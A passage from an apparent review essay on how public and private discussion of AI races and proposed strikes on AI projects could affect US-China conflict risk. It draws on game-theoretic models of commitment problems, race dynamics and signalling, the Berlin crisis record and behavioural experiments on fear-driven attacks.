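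Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins, and whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time. Striking first is worth 60 − 15 = 45. Any division that gives each side at least 45 leaves both at least as well off as attacking would, so they can settle. If a new weapon raises the first striker's chance to 75 per cent, striking first is worth 60, and no division of 100 can give 60 to both. Each state may prefer peace and promise not to strike, but neither can bind itself to keep the promise. In general, no peaceful settlement is possible when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

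An expected shift in power causes the same problem over a longer period, and leads to preventive rather than pre-emptive attacks. Suppose that striking first gives no advantage, and that state A would win a war 60 per cent of the time today but only 20 per cent of the time next year, when state B finishes an AI project. Fighting is worth 45 to A today but would be worth only 5 next year, and B would then have no need to offer A more than 5. B could promise today to leave A with 50 permanently, and both would prefer this to an immediate war. But B could get 65 by fighting next year, so A has no reason to believe the promise.

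Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies both cases. Bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate the other in time. If B's project took twenty years, B could make concessions along the way and A could catch up. Burdette and Demelash's working paper has no equations, but the beliefs it associates with preventive attack fit this account closely, because the leaders it describes expect a large and rapid shift in power.

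Timing also matters in a model by Bas and Coe (2016), in which a strong state gets imperfect intelligence about a weaker state's arms programme. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager report in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. For AI, this suggests that a forecast of superintelligence within two years could do more to provoke an attack than general talk of a race.

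*The Manhattan Trap* uses the commitment problem to argue against racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not realised this, could not see how far the US project had got, or thought they might win. The paper argues that each condition has a problem. If rivals were unaware of the stakes, there would be no race to win. The project would probably be too large to hide. And rivals that thought they might win would have to be so close behind that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

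Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would follow. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as running a data centre. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

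*The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. It relies instead on verifying an agreement, which would make cheating visible without changing those incentives. To explain the main obstacle to verification, the paper cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state. A government that has read proposals to bomb data centres has more reason to fear disclosing where its own are and what they do. Such proposals could therefore make an agreement harder to verify, even if they had no effect on whether governments wanted one.

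### Races in which nobody attacks

Most formal models of AI races leave out military attack. Tan, for example, uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before the rival does.

Tan argues that the prospect of damage D, which restrains a nuclear first strike, does not restrain states racing to deploy AGI. Let π be the probability that the AGI is safe and I the cost of deploying it. If the AGI is safe, the first state to deploy it wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected damage, so leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/π. With a cost of 10 and an even chance of safety, a state would deploy for any prize above 20, whether D were 100 or a million. Yet if D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize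 exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because a rational state would deploy there even though it expects a net loss.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, the threshold in this example falls from 20 to zero, because the state would rather take the risk itself than leave the more dangerous attempt to its rival. In this case, a greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race.

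All this assumes that a rival will certainly deploy if the state waits. If the rival might also wait, waiting might avoid the damage, so D affects the decision again. With the same numbers, the threshold rises from 20 to 70 if there is an even chance that the rival would wait, and to 120 if it certainly would. As in the assurance game, the decision depends on whether the state believes its rival would wait. Tan contrasts the result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model describes states that are still deciding whether to race, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way.

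Whether the situation Abraham and colleagues describe or Tan's fits the present depends partly on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. If they are right, that belief could move the two countries from the first situation to the second, where the size of the catastrophe no longer restrains anyone.

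In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control of a superintelligence would have to be before states preferred pausing to racing. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of this catastrophe, and they measure the harm it would do, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If two states are equally capable, there is little uncertainty about the technology and W is 1, the paper's formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.

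If W is only 0.7, those figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Saying that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage amounts to saying that W is close to 1, so a government that accepted this claim would need to fear catastrophe more before it agreed to pause. Confidence that someone can build superintelligence has a similar effect. With W back at 1, doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the figures to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is well ahead, in some cases the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it. Mutual trust would not help in those cases, because the laggard prefers to race even when it knows the leader has paused.

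Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which each state divides its effort between safety and speed, and the winner's neglect of safety may cause a disaster for everyone. Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, but it can also increase it, because states that discover they are close cut corners to win. Overall, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Tan warns that verification could similarly calm a race for years and then set off a sprint when the laggard saw that its rival was nearly finished.

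Openness about capabilities can therefore help or harm even when neither state is considering an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a rival may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they deliberately leave this out of their analysis. If they had included it, a state's discovery that it is far behind would look less reassuring. Such a state gives up and competes less in their model, but under Powell's logic it may attack while it still can.

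### Why the predicted wars are rare

Fear of being struck first seems rarely to have started a war. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, examined more than sixty wars between states since 1816 and classified only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. He argued that governments often hold back because attacking first would damage them politically. In October 1973, for instance, Israel's leaders expected an Arab attack within hours but decided not to strike first, partly to keep American support.

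Reiter's count is strong evidence against the idea that mutual fear easily leads states into war. Schelling's householder has seconds to decide and no ally whose support he needs. Governments usually have longer, and they can talk to each other. The numerical examples also leave out the political drawbacks of attacking first that Reiter emphasises, so an analyst who used them unadjusted to estimate the chance of war would predict too many attacks.

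But his count covers only pre-emptive wars, whereas most proposed attacks on AI projects would be preventive. Rendall and colleagues write that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power. Pre-emptive wars may also be rare partly because fear led states to take precautions. The Soviet Union and the United States spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that neither would be tempted to strike first. A count of wars would treat those decades of arms racing as peace. If descriptions of AI attacks have an effect, it is much more likely to appear in military budgets, secrecy and failed negotiations than in a war.

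Research is also mixed on whether arms races themselves lead to war. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that early studies linked rapid arming to war, but that later work found the link only for some kinds of arms race. In one study, most arms races were associated with a higher risk of conflict, but nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the average arms race may be a poor guide to theirs.

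None of the AI models includes description as a variable. Tan lets each state think itself more careful than its rival, but takes that belief as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, states already understand what superintelligence would mean, so an essay could not change their understanding of it. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary what states know about capabilities but not about intentions, and no player chooses what to reveal. An analyst can represent an essay's claims in any of these models by raising p or W, but has to assume that governments read and believe the essay.

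Even then, the direction of the effect may be unclear, because a text can change several beliefs at once. An essay might argue that the winner of an AI race could disarm everyone else, and also that a race would probably end in disaster. If a government in the assurance game believed both claims, its payoff from racing alone might rise from 3 to 3.5 while its payoff from a mutual race fell from 2 to 1. The required probability of restraint would then be 2/3, the same as before.

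## Models of talk: what public and private statements tell a rival

A government that reads a foreign proposal to disarm it has reason to trust the author's country less if the proposal was more likely to appear under an aggressive government than under a peaceful one. If the proposal would have appeared whatever that country's leaders wanted, it is no evidence about them. Economists and political scientists have used this reasoning to study threats, promises and provocations. Almost none of their work concerns AI, and they disagree about whether rivals learn more from public statements or private ones.

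### What one proposal should do to trust

Suppose Beijing thinks it 85 per cent likely that Washington seeks only security, and 15 per cent likely that Washington is aggressive. An American institute then publishes a proposal to use AI to disarm China. Beijing believes that such a proposal had a 20 per cent chance of appearing that year if Washington seeks only security, and a 50 per cent chance if it is aggressive. These figures are only illustrative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that Washington seeks only security:

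(0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

In this example, Washington will restrain itself if it seeks only security, and race otherwise. Beijing initially puts the probability of American restraint at 0.85. Under the starting payoffs of the assurance game, Beijing holds back if that probability is above 2/3, so a fall to 0.69 would not be enough to make it race. A belief that the winner of the race could disarm everyone else would raise the threshold to 0.8, which would also not be enough on its own, because 0.85 is still above it. But a proposal for a disarming strike may well change both beliefs. If it does, Beijing races, because 0.69 is below 0.8.

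A Washington that seeks only security might still race because it fears China. Before the proposal's publication, Beijing could put the chance of that as high as 22 per cent and still restrain itself. Afterwards, even at the lower threshold, it could tolerate only about 4 per cent.

The result depends on the gap between the 20 per cent and the 50 per cent. If American think tanks publish such papers equally often under either kind of government, the belief should stay at 0.85. An American analyst who chose his own subject and cleared the text with nobody may think it obvious that his paper was equally likely to appear under either. But a reader in Beijing may notice that the analyst's institute takes government contracts and employs former officials, and conclude that it writes what officials want to hear.

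Suppose Beijing is unsure whether the author writes for officials or is independent. If the author writes for officials, the 20 and 50 per cent figures apply. If the author is independent, the paper had a 35 per cent chance of appearing whatever Washington wanted.

| What Beijing observes | Belief that Washington seeks only security | Restraint if the threshold is 2/3 | Restraint if the threshold is 0.8 |
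|---|---|---|---|
| A proposal by an author who is certainly independent | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| A proposal by an author who is as likely as not to write for officials | 0.79 | Yes | No |
| A proposal by an author who certainly writes for officials | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| Two proposals by such authors, neither prompted by the other | 0.48 | No | No |
| No proposal, though such an author could have published one | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |

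Beijing's belief falls below 0.8 once it thinks there is more than about a 40 per cent chance that the author is writing for officials. Much of the disagreement over whether these papers do harm is therefore about how independent American authors look from abroad. The number of papers is a poor guide because analysts write in response to one another, so the tenth paper on a fashionable subject is weaker evidence than the first.

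The example also assumes that an aggressive government lets people publish. A government planning a surprise would prefer silence, and if it could impose silence without much harm to its plans, a published proposal might even be a sign of innocence. *Costly Concealment* (2022), which presents a formal model of secret policymaking, explains why a government can rarely do this. Planning a hostile policy takes communication among many people, and outsiders may notice it and retaliate. To hide it, a government has to monitor its own staff and restrict whom they talk to, which makes the policy worse. Where such planning is hard to hide, a lack of visible hostility is therefore credible reassurance.

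On this reasoning, Beijing could take some comfort if Americans published nothing about disarming strikes, because American institutions publish freely and leak often. Beijing would lose most of that comfort if it learned that Washington had asked analysts to stop writing about the subject.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most research on signalling deals with governments that want a rival to believe them, which is difficult because a bluffer can use the same words as someone who is serious. Scholars call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs the speaker nothing and binds nobody. Trager (2024) writes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that between bitter adversaries, threats without direct costs sometimes cannot change the other side's perceptions at all. A costly signal is more informative because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to send it.

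*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie their own hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to do what they said. The usual penalty is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for backing down from a public commitment.

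Suppose that carrying out a threat to sabotage a Chinese data centre would leave an American president 30 points worse off than doing nothing. If the president makes the threat in private, backing down carries no penalty, so Beijing has no reason to believe the threat. If the president makes it on television, and backing down would mean losing 40 points in political support, carrying it out becomes the less damaging choice. Beijing should now believe the threat, because a president who did not mean it would not have made it publicly. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) builds a model on this idea. In the model, the penalty for backing down grows for as long as a public confrontation lasts, and each leader can learn from this how much the other prefers war to a settlement.

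A think tank loses nothing if the government never carries out the attack it proposes, and voters will not punish a president for ignoring a paper, so the proposal is close to worthless as a threat. It can still be evidence of what people around the government think, as in the example above, and its author may be more candid because he isn't trying to threaten anyone. A president who publicly adopted the same proposal would be sending a costly signal, and would find it hard to back down later even if both governments wanted that.

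Reputation, as well as costs, can make a threat credible. Trager cites the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that a state keeps its threats honest because it will need a rival to believe it in later disputes. An analyst's reputation is for insight or accuracy, and does not depend on whether the government follows the analyst's advice.

### How an extremist can start a conflict by speaking

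*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) shows that, under some conditions, talk from someone with no power can do harm even when the rival knows exactly who is speaking and what they want. In the paper's model, two leaders choose between a hawkish action, such as building weapons or attacking, and a dovish one. Each leader knows how much they would lose by being hawkish but not how much the other would. A third player, the extremist, lives in one of the countries, knows how inclined its leader is to be hawkish, and can only make a public statement. Everyone knows that he wants his own leader to be hawkish.

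Suppose being hawkish costs each leader between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A leader gains 1 by being hawkish towards a dovish rival, and loses 6 by being dovish towards a hawkish one. Leaders with a cost below 1 are always hawkish, and those with a cost above 6 are always dovish. Leaders with costs in between are in an assurance game, and are hawkish only if they think the rival is likely enough to be hawkish. With no extremist, the model's equations imply that each leader is hawkish 20 per cent of the time and that both are dovish 64 per cent of the time.

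The extremist makes a provocative statement only if his leader is wavering, here meaning that the leader's cost is between about 2.2 and 4. Such a leader would stay dovish if nobody provoked the rival. When the extremist speaks, the rival infers that the leader is about to turn hawkish, and turns hawkish too unless its own cost is above 6. The leader foresees this and turns hawkish out of fear. The extremist keeps quiet with other leaders, because a statement would make the rival more hostile without changing the leader's choice. The chance that both sides are dovish falls from 64 to 46 per cent.

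The extremist also does damage when he stays silent, because the rival then infers that the leader is not one of the waverers, who would otherwise have been dovish. In that case the leader is hawkish 26 per cent of the time and the rival 23 per cent, both higher than if the extremist did not exist. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that gave a clue by not barking. The extremist's presence makes both leaders worse off, even if they are committed hawks, because every leader would rather face a dovish rival.

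In the earlier example, silence reassured Beijing because authors publish more often when their government is aggressive. Here silence alarms the rival, because the extremist speaks when he thinks his government needs pushing. A provocation is therefore mildly good news about the leader's original intentions. A Chinese analyst could reasonably read an adviser's call for AI dominance as a sign that the president was undecided. The analyst might still recommend racing, because the call may help persuade the president.

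The model fits some American authors better than others. An extremist's words have an effect only if they reveal something about the leader, so the extremist needs inside knowledge. The best fit is a presidential adviser, or the head of an AI company that supplies the armed forces, who wants the government to race and knows how undecided it is. An academic without access has nothing to reveal. Burdette and Demelash do not fit either, since they ask whether states might attack but do not urge any state to do so. Baliga and Sjöström add that provocateurs have more power than in their model if foreigners cannot tell them from the country's leaders. Even when foreigners can tell them apart, as Indian officials did with Pakistan's intelligence agency and its civilian government after the 2008 attack on Mumbai, the model shows how a provocation can lead to conflict.

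For the extremist to succeed, fear must also make leaders more hawkish. A hawkish extremist is powerless in conflicts where a leader who expects a hawkish rival backs down instead. Both sides can also ignore him, and if each expects the other to do so, neither has a reason to respond. But leaders may be unable to ignore him if they look weak when they do not respond. If the rival's leader gains enough popularity by answering a provocation, the only stable outcome in the model is that provocation works.

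*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) presents a later model of bargaining, in which leaders who expect a hawkish rival back down if conflict would be very damaging or if moving first brings little advantage. Nuclear weapons probably put the United States and China in this position today, which would leave an AI provocateur with little influence. But if governments came to believe that AI could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, they would expect a large advantage from moving first and much less damage from the war. The claim that AI can disarm a nuclear power therefore weakens the conditions that make provocation harmless.

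A dovish extremist can't undo the harm when fear makes leaders hawkish. Everyone knows he would call for calm whatever his leader was like, so nobody learns anything from it. But Baliga and Sjöström showed in earlier work that when both leaders send messages themselves, moderate leaders can sometimes use them to settle on restraint.

### Threats and promises that only the rival hears

A discussion can be private in two ways. A government may study an attack without telling the rival, or it may speak to the rival without telling anyone else. Audience-cost theory suggests that a threat made in the second way is ineffective, since a leader who threatens in secret can back down without penalty. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, argues that a private threat can work just as well as a public one, because the leader who receives it also answers to a public.

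Suppose Washington threatens to sabotage a Chinese data centre unless Beijing stops a training run. On an arbitrary scale, China's leaders would lose 20 by stopping and 50 if the sabotage went ahead. If Washington makes the threat privately and they think it 60 per cent likely to be real, they expect to lose 30 by refusing, so they stop. If Washington makes it publicly, they may believe it completely, but the Chinese public would see them give in. If that humiliation adds a loss of 35, they would lose 55 by stopping and 50 by refusing, so they refuse. The public threat fails even though it is more credible, and it leads to an attack that neither side may have wanted.

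By this logic, a strike proposal from a private author is an especially bad way to pressure China. It creates no audience cost for the American president, so it does not make a threat more credible. But Chinese citizens can read it, so any later Chinese concession on AI looks more like surrender.

Private promises raise the same doubt as private threats, because a leader who breaks one may face no consequences. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, gives a reason to believe some of them anyway. A leader who faces strong opposition at home takes a risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy can reveal the conversation and ruin the leader politically. Taking that risk shows that the reassurance is serious. She tests the idea on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and on the talks that led to the Oslo Accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation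 Organization in 1993.

An American president could similarly tell Beijing in secret that the United States would not use AI to threaten China's nuclear forces. The promise would be more credible, but also riskier to make, if many Americans were publicly demanding AI dominance, because exposure would then hurt the president more. The threat of exposure would give Beijing only limited protection, since Beijing could punish the president for making the promise but could not make a successor keep it. A president who needed to calm Beijing only until an AI project was finished might also decide to risk exposure.

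### What the White House reacted to during the Berlin Crisis

These theories rank public and private statements differently, and researchers can test them against historical records. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) studied more than 18,000 American documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to the city. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and an American monitoring service recorded public broadcasts and press releases. White House papers showed how worried American officials were. Katagiri and Min classified several hundred passages from each collection by hand, then trained a program to find others that expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or an American perception of it. They also counted 91 hostile actions reported in newspapers, mostly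 detentions of military convoys.

Hostile actions had the largest effect. In the April 2018 manuscript, each additional action eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by 12 to 15 per cent of its weekly average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8 per cent. A public threat from a senior official raised it by only 2 to 3 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Audience-cost theory predicts that public threats will have at least as much effect as actions and more than private threats.

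Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise. Officials have far more to read than they can absorb, and a leader speaking in public is also addressing citizens and allies, often with different messages for each. Senior Soviet officials' public statements did vary more in how threatening they were than their private ones. A foreign government can also dismiss a public signal as domestic politics. When the United States put its forces on alert in October 1973, many Soviet leaders thought President Nixon wanted to distract attention from the Watergate scandal.

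If Chinese officials interpret statements as American officials did, one more published paper about AI strikes should hardly affect them, while weapons purchases and remarks by American diplomats should affect them more. This is some reason to doubt the most alarming claims about the effects of essays. But the evidence comes from one crisis, and the researchers assumed that Soviet private threats had contributed to White House concern if both rose in the same week. Diplomats also reported only the private statements they thought worth reporting, which may partly explain why Washington took more notice of them.

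The study is also a poor guide to how governments read essays about a new technology. All the Soviet speakers in its main results were senior officials, so it does not test how governments treat unofficial authors. It measures beliefs about whether the Soviet Union was willing to use force, and Katagiri and Min note that American officials already had a much clearer picture of what Soviet forces could do. Nobody is sure what AI weapons could do, so a technical paper might influence beliefs about first-strike advantage more than Khrushchev's speeches influenced beliefs about his resolve.

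### Weapons that stop working when the rival learns of them

Some weapons that writers imagine for an AI strike would depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that a tank still works after the enemy learns of it, whereas a cyber weapon may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw it exploits. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. The Soviets took countermeasures after a spy ring told them, and the Americans needed years to regain part of what they had lost.

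A government with a secret weapon has three unsatisfactory choices. If it hides the weapon, it cannot use it to deter a rival that has never heard of it. If it announces the weapon without proof, the rival may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the weapon, the rival may learn how to defeat it. In their article *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to disclose a capability if they could replace it with another and the rival would probably struggle to counter it.

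A tool that used AI to break into China's nuclear command system would belong in the second group, so a government that had one would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Public descriptions are therefore poor evidence that such tools exist. They are more likely to come from people who do not know, or to concern methods that China would find hard to defend against. This should not reassure Beijing much, because the absence of a description is equally poor evidence that the tools do not exist.

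A public description can also weaken the attack it describes. If an American paper explains how AI might locate mobile missile launchers, Chinese engineers can test the method against their own launchers and change how they hide them. The paper may make China more suspicious of American intentions, but it also reduces what the United States could gain by striking first. In the assurance game, trust would fall, but restraint might also require less trust.

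States can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false details. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, adds that disclosure is a matter of degree. He also notes that when secrecy keeps forces from practising with a weapon in realistic conditions, they may use it badly or find that it does not work. A government that knew this would be less confident in a secret AI strike, though leaders who had seen only an impressive briefing might not know it.

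### Secrecy, leaks and the case for publishing

Secrecy can cause miscalculation inside a government as well as between governments. Green and Long write that even in classified war games, many players lack access to some of the relevant secret programmes. At best, organisers ask them to trust that certain capabilities exist and will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Officials who plan for a crisis this way might greatly overestimate what an AI attack could achieve, and no outside expert could correct them. Open analysis lets critics find such errors, as they did with the idea of melting the world's AI chips.

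A rival can also miscalculate because it does not know what would provoke an attack. Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks with nuclear weapons, but has not yet told anyone about it. If Washington had secretly decided to sabotage any Chinese project that reached a certain capability, Beijing might cross that threshold without knowing it existed. Beijing could not learn the threshold from a private analyst's published paper, but it could learn that Americans were thinking about setting one.

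Governments cannot count on keeping such plans secret, and a leaked plan may do more harm than a published one. Nobody can dismiss an authentic government plan as the opinion of an independent scholar, and the effort to hide it suggests that officials took it seriously. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Washington would draw up a detailed plan to disarm China if it sought only security, and a 50 per cent chance if it were aggressive. After a leak, Beijing's confidence that Washington seeks only security would fall from 0.85 to 0.53, compared with 0.69 after the published proposal. The damage would be smaller if Beijing already assumed that every general staff keeps such plans.

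Secrecy also makes false leaks easier to believe. According to a Tufts University report on an event about peace negotiations, relying too heavily on secrecy invites strategic leaks, whether true or false. A government that has published its thinking can cite what it published when a forged plan appears.

Even so, publication is not always safer than secrecy. Suppose a secret plan has a one in five chance of leaking, and a leak would lower Beijing's belief from 0.85 to 0.53. Suppose also that Washington could instead publish the same ideas in a form certain to lower the belief to 0.69. Beijing remains restrained as long as its belief is above a threshold. If that threshold is 2/3, publication preserves restraint, while secrecy has a 20 per cent chance of ending it. But if the published text also convinced Beijing that a first strike would work, and so raised the threshold to 0.8, publication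 would be certain to end restraint.

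## Experiments and war games: what fear and framing do to choices

In the models, a text changes what a government believes, and the new belief changes what the government does. Experimenters can test both steps on people. No published experiment seems to have measured how Chinese officials respond to an American proposal for an AI-enabled strike. But economists and psychologists have studied who attacks out of fear, survey researchers have varied what people read about China and AI, and organisers of war games have given players new weapons during a simulated nuclear crisis.

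### Attacking a stranger out of fear

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings, could earn much less from then on, and could no longer deactivate the attacker. Players could therefore attack to protect themselves as well as out of spite. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, so players were protecting themselves against spite that the others did not feel. Mutual trust made players considerably less hostile.

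In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a simpler game in which a player can pay a small sum to inflict a large loss on an opponent, who then cannot hit back. If neither attacks, both keep all their money, so a player gains only safety by attacking. A significant proportion of players attacked anyway. With groups created for the experiment, the attack rate did not depend on whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports the same pattern among 176 participants and finds that fear, not spite, led to attacks.

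Nationality did make a difference in *War or Peace?* (2017), which used this game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Each player saw a red button and the opponent's national flag. If neither American player pressed the button within 30 seconds, both received $14. Otherwise, the first to press it received $12 and the other got nothing. The Chinese and Japanese students played for comparable sums.

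This is an assurance game. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, waiting is the better choice only for someone at least 75 per cent sure that the other will wait. The students were less sure than that. Americans expected about half of their opponents to press, whatever the opponent's nationality. Chinese students expected 34 per cent of other Chinese to press, but 46 per cent of Americans. Chinese students attacked Americans 12 percentage points more often than they attacked one another, and Japanese 20 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than fellow Japanese. American students attacked all three nationalities at almost the same rate.

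The researchers then let everyone who had pressed the red button switch to a blue one, which cost both players the same small amount and left both with something. A player who wanted to hurt the opponent would have stayed with red. Among players who understood the rules, more than half switched in every country. Only 15 per cent of all the Chinese students kept attacking Japanese opponents when they had this alternative.

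These games show that fear alone can make people attack, but their rules also make attacking unusually attractive. Attacking costs a seventh of the prize, and whoever attacks first always succeeds and faces no retaliation. A government considering a strike on a nuclear power can't count on any of these conditions.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studies the fear of a rival's future strength. In its game, one player grows stronger between two rounds of bargaining. In each round, the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. Declining players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding commitment, as Powell's theory of war predicts. They also fought less when the two could communicate or play repeatedly. The effect of communication is encouraging for talks between governments, but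 the messages in the game came from the players who would make the decisions, while most published proposals for AI attacks come from people who don't make such decisions.

### Changing what people hear about China

The second experiment in *War or Peace?* is the closest published test of whether public talk leads to pre-emptive attacks. The researchers randomly assigned 127 American adults to watch one of two real CNN interviews about economic relations with China. In one, former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson presented the relationship as largely good for both countries. In the other, Peter Kiernan, a former Goldman Sachs partner, presented it as much more competitive. The viewers then played the red-button game for money against a Chinese and a Japanese opponent.

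People who had watched Kiernan attacked Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. Among Paulson's viewers, the gap was 3 points, which could easily be chance. Kiernan's viewers also expected 59 per cent of Chinese players to attack them, compared with 51 per cent among Paulson's viewers. Their anger about China's rise averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for Paulson's viewers. They trusted the Chinese people and government slightly less, but the difference could be chance, and a statistical analysis linked the attacks to anger rather than to lost trust. If this is right, theories based only on what a text reveals about a rival's intentions leave out much of the text's effect.

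The evidence for the effect on attacks is weak, however. If the interviews had made no difference, gaps as unequal as 13 and 3 points would still appear about 7 per cent of the time. With roughly 64 people in each group, the difference amounts to about six people. The groups had also attacked at different rates in a practice round before they saw any interview, a difference the researchers tried to correct for. And because everyone watched one of the two interviews, the experiment cannot show whether Kiernan made people more aggressive or Paulson made them less so.

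The payoffs may also have limited how much either interview could affect players' choices. In this version of the game, attacking paid better once a player thought the chance of being attacked was above one in three. Both groups estimated that chance at above one in two on average, so a typical viewer who cared only about money would have attacked after either interview.

An earlier experiment dealt with AI directly. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported it in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. They told a sample of Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a senior American official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a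 catastrophic war. The third quoted Stephen Hawking, gave the same warning and called for AI that would benefit all people.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the articles changed support for working with China much. Since the Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war, the warning alone cannot explain the result, and the speaker or the wording may have mattered more.

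Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment could not show what talk of a race does to people who have not yet accepted the idea. It also took place several years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used a similar system. The finding that many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating may be less dated. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more investment in military AI.

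Newer framing experiments on AI and war are very small. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* had 42 participants, recruited from an online group linked to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. About half of them first imagined being the American president. In the scenario, a Chinese AI has begun rapidly improving itself, China is about to give it control of the country's armed forces, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. Of this group, 38 per cent, or about eight people, authorised the strike.

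Everyone then estimated the chance of several kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates, averaging 28 per cent rather than 23 for mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres, and 19 per cent rather than 13 for a robust joint pause in AI development. The researcher suggests that thinking about a crisis might encourage cooperation. But these were forecasts for the next century, not measures of willingness to cooperate now, and people who have just imagined a war may simply expect it to frighten governments into an agreement. In another small experiment, facing a similar decision did not significantly change 40 Americans' support for cooperation.

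Large polls from 2026 give a better picture of American opinion, although they cannot show what caused it. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that only 22 per cent thought it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean losing the lead to China. Both answers can be sincere, because someone can value leadership but value stricter regulation more. A politician could claim public support for either racing or restraint by quoting only one of the polls.

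### Provocation and the Chinese public

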